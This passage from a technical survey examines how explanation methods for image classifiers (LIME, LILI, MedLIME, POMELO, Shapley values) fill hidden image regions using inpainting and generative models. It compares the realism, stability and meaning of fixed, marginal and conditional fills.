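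### Removing an object and rebuilding a scene

An inpainting model is much better at replacing an object with background than at replacing the background around an object. Agarwal and Nguyen used a segmentation network to locate the bird in each of 50 photographs, then ran DeepFill twice on each photograph, once to fill in the bird's region and once to fill in everything else. DeepFill replaced the bird realistically by continuing the water or foliage across the gap, but it filled the bird's surroundings with feathers and beaks.

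Much of this comes from DeepFill's training, in which it learned to fill gaps from the surrounding scene. It continues nearby textures into the gap, so if only plumage is visible, it fills the gap with more plumage. Filling in the background around an object is also harder than filling a gap in the background, because a duck could be on a lake, on a lawn or in a zoo, while a gap surrounded by water has few plausible fillings. When many backgrounds are possible, a single completion is a poor substitute for the average over possible completions, even if it looks perfect.

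Agarwal and Nguyen concluded that inpainting suits searches that remove evidence but not searches that preserve it, whereas Chang and colleagues had chosen the opposite. The table only partly supports Agarwal and Nguyen's conclusion. MP2 with DeepFill beats FIDO on both measures, but MP2 with a simple blur also beats it, so much of the difference comes from the search method. Both papers may be right about their own problem. Removing evidence lets an optimiser easily exploit accidental weaknesses in the classifier, while preserving it requires the inpainting model to generate a whole scene.

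LIME and the Shapley value require the inpainting model to fill in both objects and backgrounds, because their masks range from showing only the background to showing only the object. Kernel SHAP gives high weight to masks with just one or two visible superpixels, where the inpainting model has the least context.

### LILI and larger masks

In 2026, Lindl and colleagues updated LIME-G with LaMa, a model designed to fill large and irregular holes, and called the new method LILI. LaMa converts part of its internal data into spatial frequencies. Since each frequency depends on the whole image, even LaMa's early layers can use information from distant parts of the image. Newer models produce better images, but LaMa is small and fast, which matters because LIME usually needs 1,000 images per explanation.

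Using LaMa, a better inpainting model, made one problem worse because it could redraw a hidden object from the thin remnants that quickshift leaves outside a superpixel. The superpixel then looks unimportant, since the object is still in the image. In a photograph of rose hips, for example, a mask covered three of the fruits almost completely, and LaMa put them back.

LILI therefore enlarges the masks by $m$ pixels:

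1. It traces the outline of each superpixel.
2. It adds every pixel in a square that extends $m$ pixels around each point of the outline.
3. For each sample, it combines the enlarged masks of all hidden superpixels and passes the result to LaMa.

The first two steps run only once per superpixel, so they take little time. With the larger mask, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background. In another example, the class probability stayed high with the original mask but fell sharply with a mask enlarged by 8 pixels.

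The enlarged masks also cover parts of superpixels that should stay visible. For a superpixel of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarging the mask by 3 pixels on each side increases the hidden area by 41%, and enlarging it by 8 pixels more than doubles it. If the superpixel is visible but all its neighbours are hidden, an 8-pixel enlargement leaves only its central 16 by 16 pixels visible, a quarter of its area. Some of the superpixel's effect on the output is then attributed to its neighbours.

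Larger masks also cannot help when a substantial part of the object is still visible. This is nearly always the case when a coin flip decides whether each superpixel is hidden and the object spans several superpixels. LaMa can then reconstruct the object from the visible part. For example, if a dog's ear is visible, a realistic completion includes the rest of the dog. Inpainting therefore works best when regions cover whole objects, or when the mask rule hides neighbouring superpixels together.

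### How realistic the samples are

To measure realism, Lindl and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images. A program runs Inception-v3 on every image and records the 2,048 numbers that come out of its last pooling layer, near the end of the network. It then calculates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these numbers for the real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ for the altered ones. The distance is

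$$\lVert \mu - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{trace}\!\Big(\Sigma + \Sigma_g - 2\,(\Sigma\,\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big).$$

If each image had only one feature, the distance would be $(\mu-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\mu$ and $\mu_g$ are the means and $\sigma$ and $\sigma_g$ are the standard deviations. The distance is zero when both collections have the same average features and the same spread.

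Lindl and colleagues compared 10,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,000 altered copies, five of each photograph. They used smaller sets of 100 photographs for the other measurements, with Inception-v3 as the classifier:

| | LIME, mean colour | LIME-G, DeepFill | LILI, LaMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet inception distance | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency metric, original masks | −1.625 | −1.637 | −1.766 |
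| Saliency metric, best enlargement | – | −1.744 (8 pixels) | −1.816 (3 pixels) |
| Agreement of rankings between runs | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7–9.2 | 12.1–12.6 |

LILI's samples were by far the closest to real photographs, but the distance measures realism, not whether the hidden object is gone. Five exact copies of each photograph would score zero, the best possible result, so a model that redraws the object scores better than one that removes it. Some of LILI's advantage could come from redrawing hidden objects, which the larger masks are meant to prevent.

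LIME-G's score is surprising because DeepFill's pictures were further from real photographs than pictures with flat patches of colour. Lindl and colleagues used a reimplementation of DeepFill, which may not match Agarwal and Nguyen's version. Coin-flip masks are also hard to fill, because they remove half of the picture in scattered pieces. Whatever the reason, using an inpainting model does not guarantee more realistic samples.

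LILI's lead over LIME on the saliency metric is a modest 0.19, equivalent to getting the same class probability from a crop about 17% smaller, provided the crop exceeds 5% of the picture. The effect of enlarging the masks is less certain. LILI scored best when they were enlarged by 3 pixels and worst at 8 pixels, while LIME-G scored best at 8. The lower and upper quartiles of scores across the 100 photographs were more than a point apart, so differences of 0.05 could easily be chance.

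### Whether inpainting makes LIME more stable

Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME-G gave more consistent explanations than LIME. Lindl and colleagues found the reverse, for LIME-G and, by a smaller margin, for LILI. The two experiments differed in nearly every respect:

| | Agarwal and Nguyen | Lindl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in ordinary LIME | Grey | Mean colour of each superpixel |
| Classifier | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
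| Superpixels | SLIC, 50 or 150 | Quickshift |
| Samples per run | 500 | 1,000 |
| Runs and photographs | 5 runs on 1,000 | 10 runs on 100 |
| Mask enlargement for LIME-G | None | 5 pixels |
| Measure | Similarity of whole heatmaps | Kendall's $W$ for ten superpixels |
| LIME | 0.573 (50), 0.155 (150) | 0.889 |
| LIME-G | 0.667 (50), 0.379 (150) | 0.723 |

The figures for Agarwal and Nguyen are Spearman rank correlations between the heatmaps of two runs. LIME-G also did better on their two other measures. Kendall's $W$ measures agreement among several rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. Lindl and colleagues applied it to the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients, ignoring sign.

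The two measures are related. With $m$ runs and no ties, the average Spearman correlation between pairs of runs is

$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}.$$

For ten runs, this conversion gives later results of 0.88 for LIME, 0.84 for LILI and 0.69 for LIME-G. LIME-G was close to its earlier 0.67 with 50 superpixels, while LIME rose from 0.57, so the reversal occurred mainly because LIME was much more stable.

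The change from grey to mean colour is a plausible cause. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute LIME's instability to the near-zero outputs of the grey samples, which leave the regression fitting mostly noise. The mean colour preserves more of the picture and probably avoids this problem more often. But the colour change cannot be the whole explanation. Doubling the samples and ranking only the ten strongest superpixels should have helped LIME-G as well, so something else must have worsened its results, perhaps the enlarged masks or the different version of DeepFill. Comparing grey, mean-colour and inpainted fills under otherwise identical conditions would settle the question, but neither paper includes this experiment.

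In Agarwal and Nguyen's experiment, the results also depended on the type of photograph. LIME-G had its largest advantage mostly on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects. LIME was more stable on many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects. In those photographs, the class probability of the LIME-G samples stayed high whatever was hidden, so the regression had little variation to fit.

Another reason inpainting can reduce stability, Lindl and colleagues suggest, is that the fill for a superpixel depends on the rest of the mask. A small example shows how this affects the regression. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of the brightnesses of two neighbouring patches of sky, each 0.8. If one patch is hidden, the inpainting model continues the sky from the other and restores 0.8. If both are hidden, it fills them with a dark forest of brightness 0.3.

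| Visible | Score, black fill | Score, inpainted fill |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Left only | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Right only | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.6 |

With the black fill, a linear fit reproduces all four scores exactly, with a coefficient of 0.8 for each patch. With the inpainted fill, the coefficients are 0.5 and every prediction is off by 0.25, even though the classifier is linear. The error depends on which masks are sampled, so the coefficients vary more from run to run. Lindl and colleagues point out that the same property can be an advantage, because an object that spans two superpixels disappears only when the mask hides both.

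### Medical images and masked autoencoders

*MedLIME*, from 2026, uses a masked autoencoder as the inpainting model. This network learns by reconstructing images with many of their square patches missing, so it is already trained to fill scattered holes. The method divides each image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels instead of superpixels. It draws 4,000 masks that hide between 30% and 70% of the squares, fills in the hidden squares and fits LIME's linear model.

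The tests measured how well the explanations matched areas that experts had marked as abnormal, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These are averages over three classifiers:

| Images | LIME | MedLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.028 | 0.110 |
| Chest X-rays, various findings | 0.145 | 0.254 |
| Capsule endoscopy | 0.192 | 0.368 |
| Circuit boards with defects | 0.079 | 0.257 |

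MedLIME took 39 seconds per explanation, compared with 24 for LIME. Inpainting is only one of its three changes to LIME. It also adjusts each picture before the classifier receives it, and pulls the attributions towards an average of the explanations for several hundred similar past cases. This averaging could improve the match with the experts' markings without describing the classifier more accurately. If most pneumonias in the collection are in the lower lung, the average shifts the attributions towards the lower lung even when the classifier has used a label in the corner of the X-ray.

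### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. Such models can produce more convincing completions than DeepFill or LaMa. Different random starts also give different completions, so diffusion models could in principle be used to estimate the average over plausible pictures.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used one of them, Stable Diffusion, to test a program that finds harbor seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay in Alaska. They hid whole seals, using outlines from Segment Anything, and had the model fill the gaps with natural background. The program no longer found any seals in 36 of 44 photographs. Its average confidence fell from 0.70 to 0.11, counting photographs without detections as 0. The program therefore relied mainly on the seals rather than the ice around them.

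They then had the inpainting model replace the seals with boats. Only 20 of the 44 pictures contained a plausible boat, and the program still reported a seal in half of those. These errors, which a flat fill would not have revealed, show the program's maintainers which pictures to add to its training data.

To test the background, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues generated new scenes and pasted the original seals into them, rather than having the model rebuild a scene around each seal. This method is a superimposed fill. Detections disappeared in only 42 of the 660 resulting pictures, mostly those set on beaches, rocks or snow.

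*Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) tests Sybil, a network that predicts a patient's risk of lung cancer from a CT scan. It replaces nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, with healthy tissue using a diffusion bridge, a type of diffusion model that starts from the scan with a hole in it and changes only the hole. Two radiologists examined 40 small blocks of tissue, half of them real, and were right 57% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With so few blocks, the test could have missed a moderate ability to distinguish real from generated tissue.

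Sobieski and colleagues fill each nodule once and reuse the result in every combination. A scan with five nodules needs five fills and 32 runs of Sybil, which is enough to compute exact Shapley values and measure how pairs of nodules interact. The fill for one nodule does not depend on which others are hidden, so the method also avoids the problem in the example with the two patches of sky. This works because nodules are small and separate. It would not work for neighbouring superpixels of one dog, because each fill would continue the parts of the dog next to it.

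The same model can also add a nodule. Sobieski and colleagues copy one from another patient, add some noise and let the model remove the noise, which blends the nodule into its new surroundings. When they moved a known nodule around the lung, Sybil's response changed with the location. Removing existing nodules could not have mapped this bias as systematically.

Diffusion is also becoming common in tests of explanations, as in Zhu (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*.

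### Evidence that comes from the fill

A realistic fill can still mislead, because the inpainting model may draw something the classifier responds to. The feathers DeepFill draws in the background are evidence for "bird", so hiding a piece of sky could raise the output and make the sky appear to count against the prediction. If the fill looks like a different class, the output falls and the hidden region appears to support the prediction more than it does. A grey patch can cause both errors too, but it is much easier to spot in the altered picture than a realistic fill.

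Some of the evidence that an inpainting model adds to an image is invisible to people. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues show two similar fills, one that led to no detection and one that led to the detection of a seal with a confidence of 0.45. They used the same random seed throughout, so they did not measure how often a new fill would have changed the result. Generating several fills for the same mask would show how much of an attribution is due to the fill.

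The fills also depend on the model's training data. LaMa was trained on photographs of places and faces. It did very well on ImageNet photographs, but on drone images of seals it often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills, and Aghakishiyeva and colleagues rejected it. With Stable Diffusion, the fills also depend on the text prompt. They prompted it for a "photorealistic natural background scene", which rules out a second seal even where one would be likely.

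The inpainting model in *Auditing Sybil* is deliberately biased toward healthy tissue. Nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of the lung, so the model has learned to draw healthy tissue almost everywhere. A model trained mostly on patients with pneumonia might instead fill a hole with diseased tissue, and hiding the real disease would then barely change the classifier's output.

Another way to get a healthy fill is to steer the generator towards the class "healthy". *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) does this in two ways to produce reference images for path attribution, a different family of explanations. One uses feedback from the classifier, and the other uses a diffusion model that has learned the classes itself. The first risks circularity, because if the classifier wrongly relies on a hospital's label in the image, the generator could change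 that label and leave the disease in place.

Running time determines which of these models are practical. The running times in Lindl and colleagues' tests imply about 4 milliseconds per fill with DeepFill and 8 with LaMa. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues needed about 3 seconds per picture with Stable Diffusion, even with simple rectangular masks. At that rate, the 1,000 samples for one LIME explanation would take 50 minutes, and averaging over ten completions per mask would take more than eight hours. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues recommend such fills for checking a model before use and for investigating its errors, not for routine explanations.

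## Drawing whole perturbed images from a generative model

Inpainting still hides some superpixels and keeps the rest, which works badly for a feature that covers many of them. If the hair in a portrait takes up 15 of 65 superpixels, hiding each superpixel with probability 1/2 hides all the hair in only one of 32,768 samples on average. In the other samples, some hair stays visible, and a good inpainting model fills in the rest in the same colour. The classifier therefore hardly ever receives the same face with different hair.

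*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) uses a generative model, without masks, to draw complete new portraits that resemble the original but may differ from it in any part. Since the model has learned which features occur together, it can change all the hair and the eyebrows from blond to black at once. *POMELO* then fits a linear model, as LIME does, to relate the classifier's output to how much each superpixel changed.

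### Encoding, altering and decoding

The method needs a generative model that can also map an image back to the latent vector that produces it. The generator in *GANchors* could not do this, so David and colleagues had to search for a matching vector. Ademi and colleagues tried two kinds of model that can map in both directions.

A normalizing flow is a network built entirely from invertible steps. In one direction it turns a list of random numbers, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, into an image. In the other it recovers exactly the list that belongs to a given image. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) had already used flows to alter pictures without changing what they show. If $G$ is the flow and $x$ the original portrait, POMELO computes

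$$t = G^{-1}(x), \qquad \tilde{t} = (1-\lambda) \odot t + \lambda \odot t^{*}, \qquad \tilde{x} = G(\tilde{t}),$$

where $t^{*}$ is a fresh random vector. The numbers in $\lambda$ are also random, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the new latent vector is on average halfway between the original and a random face.

The second kind is a diffusion model whose steps can be deterministic. Run forwards, it turns the portrait into an image that looks like noise but still determines the original. Run backwards, it removes the noise again. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the noise that the network detects in the image $x_k$ at step $k$, and let $\alpha_k$ be a fixed number that says how much of the picture is left at that step. One backward step is

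$$x_{k-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{k-1}}\;\frac{x_k - \sqrt{1-\alpha_k}\,\epsilon_k}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{k-1}-\sigma_k^2}\;\epsilon_k + \sigma_k\, \xi .$$

The fraction is the network's current estimate of the clean picture. The second term puts back slightly less noise than before, and $\xi$ is new random noise whose strength $\sigma_k$ is proportional to a setting $\eta$. With $\eta = 0$ the process returns the original almost exactly, and with $\eta = 1$ it is as random as an ordinary diffusion model. Ademi and colleagues used $\eta = 0.4$ with 50 steps in each direction, which gives a different but related portrait each time.

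Unlike LIME, both models need training images from the classifier's dataset or a similar one. Sarpong and Commey point out that someone also has to verify that the extra model is valid.

### Scoring how much each superpixel changed

Earlier methods had altered images in a similar way using autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from that list. *ALIME* (2019) used one only to judge how close LIME's samples were to the original. *VAE-LIME* (Schockaert, Macher and Schmitz, 2020) drew new samples from one to explain predictions in ironmaking. For images, the difficulty was choosing the linear model's inputs. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) noted that LIME's list of zeros and ones has no counterpart in a latent space, and fitted the linear model to user-defined attributes.

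*MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) fits the surrogate model directly to the pixels of handwritten digits. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) fits a decision tree to the latent vectors, then subtracts generated images of the same class from the original to show what can vary without changing the class.

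POMELO keeps superpixels but lets each entry $z_j$ of the mask take any value between 0 and 1. It is 1 if superpixel $j$ is unchanged and 0 if it has changed as much as possible. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a pixel of brightness $x_u$ can change by at most $x_u$ or $1-x_u$, whichever is larger, so the score is

$$z_j = 1 - \frac{\sum_{u \in J_j} |x_u - \tilde{x}_u|}{\sum_{u \in J_j} \max(x_u,\, 1-x_u)} .$$

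Here is the calculation for two invented superpixels of four grey pixels each, from a portrait whose hair turns from blond to dark:

| | Hair | Cheek |
|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 |
| New pixels | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.55 |
| Total change | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Largest possible change | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Score $z_j$ | 0.33 | 0.90 |

The rest works as in LIME, except that the weights come from the similarity of the two images instead of a count of hidden regions. If the probability of "blond" falls from 0.95 to 0.05 as the hair's score falls from 1 to 0.33, and nothing else affects it, the hair's coefficient is 0.9 / 0.67 = 1.35. This is more than a probability can change, because the coefficient extrapolates to a score of 0. POMELO's attributions are therefore not on the same scale as LIME's.

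The score measures the amount of change but not the kind. If a dark curl moves a few pixels sideways across a pale background, many pixels change a lot while the hair colour stays the same. The linear model is then fitted to a large change in the hair that had no effect, which lowers the hair's coefficient.

### Realistic, varied and close to the original

Ademi and colleagues set out three criteria for a good way of drawing samples:

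- **Distribution alignment:** if the original image comes from the data distribution, the altered images should too.
- **Diversity:** the altered images should differ from the original in many directions and reach different classes.
- **Locality:** they should stay close to the original, so that the explanation is still about that image.

A method can easily achieve two of realism, locality and diversity by giving up the third. Exact copies of the portrait are realistic and local, but they give the linear model no variation to fit. Portraits of random other people are realistic and diverse but are not close to the original. Filling superpixels with random colours can give diverse outputs while keeping most of the photograph, but the pictures are unrealistic. Sometimes the data force a compromise. If real images of some kind vary in only one or two ways, no method can produce more varied images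 around them without leaving the data distribution.

For the flow, the mean and spread of $\lambda$ control the balance between diversity and locality. A value near 0 returns the original image, and a value near 1 returns an unrelated one. Ademi and colleagues chose the settings by hand after looking at samples, because a systematic search would have taken too much computation. Their results therefore apply to only one of many possible trade-offs between diversity and locality.

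### Hair colour in celebrity portraits

They tested the method on celebrity portraits from CelebA, scaled down to 64 by 64 pixels. The classifier, a small convolutional network called ResNet18, labelled people as blond, black-haired, grey-haired, brown-haired or bald with 91% accuracy. Each explanation used 800 altered portraits and SLIC superpixels. The description of the experiment gives 65 superpixels per picture, but the table of settings gives 35. For comparison, they ran LIME with four fixed fills and with a diffusion model that inpainted hidden superpixels.

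To measure distribution alignment, they recorded the features that a ResNet18 trained on CelebA computes just before its output. They described the features of 30,000 training portraits by a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The Mahalanobis score of an image with features $h$ is its distance from the nearest class mean, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies:

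$$\min_c\; (h-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c) .$$

A high score means that the image is unlike the training portraits. The averages were:

| Images | Score | Difference from real portraits |
|---|---|---|
| POMELO, flow | 398 | −15 |
| Real portraits not used in training | 413 | 0 |
| POMELO, diffusion | 415 | +2 |
| Inpainting | 418 | +5 |
| Mean colour | 423 | +10 |
| Blur | 496 | +83 |
| Grey | 611 | +198 |
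| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 640 | +227 |
| Black | 717 | +304 |
| Random noise | 1,388 | +975 |

By this measure, a photograph of a truck is more like a portrait than a portrait with black patches is. Portraits with patches filled in mean colour, LIME's default, average only 10 points from real portraits, so switching from black to mean colour closes 97% of the gap without a generative model. The flow's average is further from the real portraits' 413 than mean colour's is.

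The flow probably scores lower than real portraits because its pictures are more average. Mixing two independent Gaussian vectors with POMELO's settings gives a vector with 68% of the usual variance, which should produce fewer unusual faces. The lower score does not mean that the flow's pictures are more realistic than photographs.

Mean colour did well partly because the pictures are small. With 65 superpixels, each covers about 63 pixels, so averaging the colour within each one blurs the picture only mildly. On full-size ImageNet photographs, where superpixels are much larger, Lindl and colleagues found mean-colour samples clearly less realistic than LaMa's. A two-dimensional map of the same portrait features also showed a slight shift for the mean-colour images and none for the generated ones.

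The more serious problem is that filling a superpixel with its mean colour doesn't remove features the classifier recognises by their average colour. The average of blond hair is blond, so the images stay realistic but the classifier's output hardly changes. Mean colour did well on locality and badly on diversity, as expected of a fill that changes the image so little.

Ademi and colleagues measured diversity by the entropy of the predicted classes,

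$$-\sum_c p_c \log p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of altered portraits that receive class $c$. It is 0 if every portrait gets the same class and highest if all five classes are equally common. The diffusion version of POMELO scored highest, at 1.48. (The maximum is 1.61 with natural logarithms and 2.32 with base 2.) Inpainting scored lower because it rarely changed all of the hair. The black fill was poor on both diversity and locality.

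The black fill also shifted the predictions towards black hair, the same kind of error that Agarwal and Nguyen found when grey fill led to predictions of jigsaw puzzles. Black patches over a blond person's hair look like black hair and lower the output sharply, but they change little on a black-haired person.

#### Overlap, stability and cost

The explanations made with generated portraits overlapped more with the hand-outlined hair than LIME's did, and the flow did best. It is less clear whether the advantage was in precision (the share of the highlighted area that is hair) or recall (the share of the hair that is highlighted). The main text of *POMELO* stresses precision, but the appendix describes precision as about equal and reports the gain in recall.

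A gain in recall would be partly automatic. When the generative model recolours all the hair at once, every hair superpixel changes along with the output, so all of them can be marked as important. Even if the classifier used only the fringe, the map could cover all the hair and score well. The overlap is good evidence that POMELO finds the feature as a whole, but weak evidence about which part the classifier uses.

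Mean colour gave the most stable explanations. Ademi and colleagues explained 80 portraits five times each and measured how far the runs were from their average. Mean colour was about ten times as stable as the two versions of POMELO, inpainting, grey and black. Blur was about three times as stable as those five methods, and black was the least stable. All the methods were far more consistent than random explanations. Mean colour's lead may mean little, since a fill that barely affects the output produces small coefficients, which cannot vary much.

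Drawing 1,000 samples took about 2 seconds with fixed fills, 5 with the flow and 35 with diffusion. Larger photographs would take longer. The flow adds only a modest delay and, unlike any masking method, lets a user compare several segmentations with little extra computation. POMELO draws its pictures without reference to the superpixels, so a user can divide the portrait differently and compute a new explanation from the same pictures and classifier outputs.

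Each method tended to do best when the deletion test replaced pixels the same way the method did, so the tests did not show which explanations were best.

### When two features always change together

The main objection to POMELO is that it can credit a region just because that region changes along with the one that matters. Ademi and colleagues themselves raise a hypothetical case in which every blond person in the training data has blue eyes. The generative model then never draws blond hair with brown eyes, so hair and eyes change together in every sample, and the explanation highlights both.

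Suppose the classifier uses only the hair and the two scores are always equal. A coefficient of 1.35 for the hair and 0 for the eyes then fits the outputs perfectly, but so does any other split of 1.35 between them. LIME's penalty on large coefficients favours an equal split, 0.675 each. More samples cannot help, because the hair and eyes never change separately. LIME's coin flips avoid this problem because they hide the eyes independently of the hair.

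In real data, hair and eye colour are rarely perfectly correlated. Some blond people have brown eyes, and a good generative model will occasionally draw them. With enough such portraits, the fit can shift most of the credit to the hair. The eyes may keep some of it, because the hair's score measures only how many pixels changed and by how much, so the eyes can still add information about whether the hair is blond.

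Ademi and colleagues reply that this makes POMELO a useful debugging tool. A developer who sees highlighted eyes in an explanation of hair colour learns that the data contain a correlation the classifier might exploit. They acknowledge that the method "explains the model and the underlying data distribution together". A known example is a collection of horse photographs, many of which carry a copyright tag. A generative model trained on it would learn to draw the tag with the horse, and the explanation would mark where the tag is.

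The reply is convincing when the aim is to find suspicious regions, but much less so when it is to clear a classifier of suspicion. If the classifier recognises horses by their shape, the highlighted tag is a false alarm that wastes some of the developer's time. If it relies only on the tag, the explanation highlights the horse too and makes a bad classifier look partly right. The wolf classifier that relied on snow would also look partly right, because a generative model trained on its 20 photographs would only draw wolves in snow.

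The reply also depends on the generative model having learned the correlation. If a developer trains it on a similar dataset without copyright tags, it would not learn to add or remove them, and the explanations could miss a classifier's dependence on the tag. Ademi and colleagues did not test whether POMELO would expose a correlation they had planted. They assume CelebA has no dominant one because the explanations matched the outlined hair and looked reasonable on inspection.

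A developer can check a suspicious region by changing it alone. For the portraits, this means giving a blond person brown eyes and running the classifier again. The generative model might never produce this picture, but if the classifier's output stays the same, the eyes probably received credit because their color changed along with the hair in the generated images.

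## What an explanation means under each way of filling

Each way of filling the hidden regions defines $v(S)$, the output with only the superpixels in $S$ visible, differently. POMELO may therefore give credit to eyes that get none from LIME, and both calculations can be correct.

### Three definitions of the output

Let $x_S$ be the visible part of the image, $r_{\bar S}$ a fixed fill for the hidden part, and $X$ a random image from the data distribution. The three definitions are

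$$v_{\text{fixed}}(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}),$$

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big].$$

The fixed version is the classifier's output for a single altered picture. The marginal version averages the output over hidden content drawn independently of the visible part, for example by superimposing random photographs from the classifier's dataset. The conditional version averages the output over plausible completions of the visible part. Inpainting and surrogate models are meant to approximate this average. Many papers call marginal values "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold".

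Shapley values add up to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$, and $v(\varnothing)$ depends on the fill, so the fill also determines what they explain. With a fixed fill, they explain why the classifier's output differs from its output for a grey or blurred picture. With the other two fills, they explain why it differs from the classifier's average output.

A marginal fill can take all its replacement values from one case or take each from a separate case, and the two methods can give different results. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, which are both 0 in half of all cases and both 1 in the other half. The average output is 0.5 if both replacement values come from the same case, and 0.25 if each comes from a separate case. Laying one photograph over all the hidden superpixels is therefore a different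 method from using a new photograph for each.

Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that marginal and conditional values coincide when the features are independent. Regions of a photograph hardly ever are.

### Where the methods belong

Covert, Lundberg and Lee's framework describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises the results. The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to build more than 60 new methods. They classified four of the methods below, but not anchors or LILI, whose rows apply the same scheme.

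| Method | Hidden regions | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Fixed fill | Class probability | Linear model |
| Kernel SHAP | Marginal fill | Class probability | Shapley values |
| Anchors | Other photographs, roughly a marginal fill | Whether the top class survives | Sufficient set |
| Prediction difference analysis | Approximately conditional fill | Class probability | Effect of hiding one patch |
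| FIDO | Inpainting | Log-odds of the class | Sufficient region |
| LILI | Inpainting | Class probability | Linear model |

LIME and LILI differ mainly in the fill, so we can learn about fills by comparing them. Comparing LIME with anchors doesn't help with this because they differ in every column. POMELO fits the scheme poorly because it has no set of hidden regions.

Covert and colleagues also require that, once a method has removed a feature, the output no longer depend on that feature's original value. Filling with plain grey meets this requirement, but they point out that blurring does not. LIME's default fill also fails, because it uses the superpixel's mean colour, which is calculated from the pixels it is supposed to hide.

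They also argue that conditional removal is the only kind consistent with the axioms of probability. The example below shows what is at stake.

### The beak and the wing

Suppose that half of the images in a collection contain a beak, half contain a wing, and the two always occur together. Classifier $f$ outputs 1 if there is a beak and 0 otherwise, and ignores the wing. The numbers follow an abstract example by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. For an image with both parts, the outputs are:

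| Visible | Fixed fill (blank) | Marginal fill | Conditional fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Beak only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wing only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Shapley value of beak* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| *Shapley value of wing* | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The marginal and conditional columns differ only where the wing alone is visible. The marginal fill takes the beak's region from a random image, which has a beak half of the time. The conditional fill takes it from an image with a wing, which always has a beak. Under the conditional fill, the wing therefore raises the output from 0.5 to 1 if it is added before the beak and adds nothing if it is added after, an average of 0.25. The beak's average is also 0.25.

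A classifier $g$ that reads only the wing gives the same output as $f$ for every real image. Its conditional values are also the same as $f$'s, 0.25 each for the beak and the wing. Its marginal values are 0 for the beak and 0.5 for the wing, the reverse of $f$'s, so only the marginal values distinguish the two classifiers.

The distinction rests entirely on images that never occur. Let a classifier output 1 for images with both parts, 0 for images with neither, $a$ for a beak without a wing and $b$ for a wing without a beak. Its marginal values are

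$$\phi_{\text{beak}} = \frac{1 + a - b}{4}, \qquad \phi_{\text{wing}} = \frac{1 - a + b}{4}.$$

For $f$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$; for $g$, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. If $a = b$, both parts get 0.25, so the marginal values are the same whether the classifier needs both parts ($a = b = 0$) or either part is enough ($a = b = 1$).

Perfect correlation is an extreme case. Suppose instead that the two parts agree in 90% of images, with each still present in half. The marginal values stay the same. For $f$, the conditional output with only the wing visible falls from 1 to 0.9, which gives

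$$\phi_{\text{beak}} = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.9) = 0.30,$$

$$\phi_{\text{wing}} = \tfrac12(0.9 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.20.$$

For $g$, the values are 0.20 and 0.30. The conditional value is now higher for the part that each classifier reads, but only by 0.10, the share of images in which the parts disagree. If the parts agreed in 99% of images, the gap would be 0.01.

In practice, an inpainting model can easily shrink or remove a gap this small. If the model draws a beak next to a visible wing in 97% of its completions instead of 90%, the gap shrinks to 0.03. If it always returns the most likely completion, it always draws the beak, and the gap disappears.

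### The case for staying on the data manifold

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional values. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training controls a classifier's outputs only for inputs like the real ones.
2. Two classifiers that agree on all real inputs behave identically in use, so they should get the same explanation.
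3. Marginal fills combine parts of different inputs into ones that do not occur, so they can give such classifiers different explanations.
4. Conditional fills use only inputs that could occur, so explanations should use them.

In general, a classifier's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can make an explanation misrepresent its behaviour on real ones.

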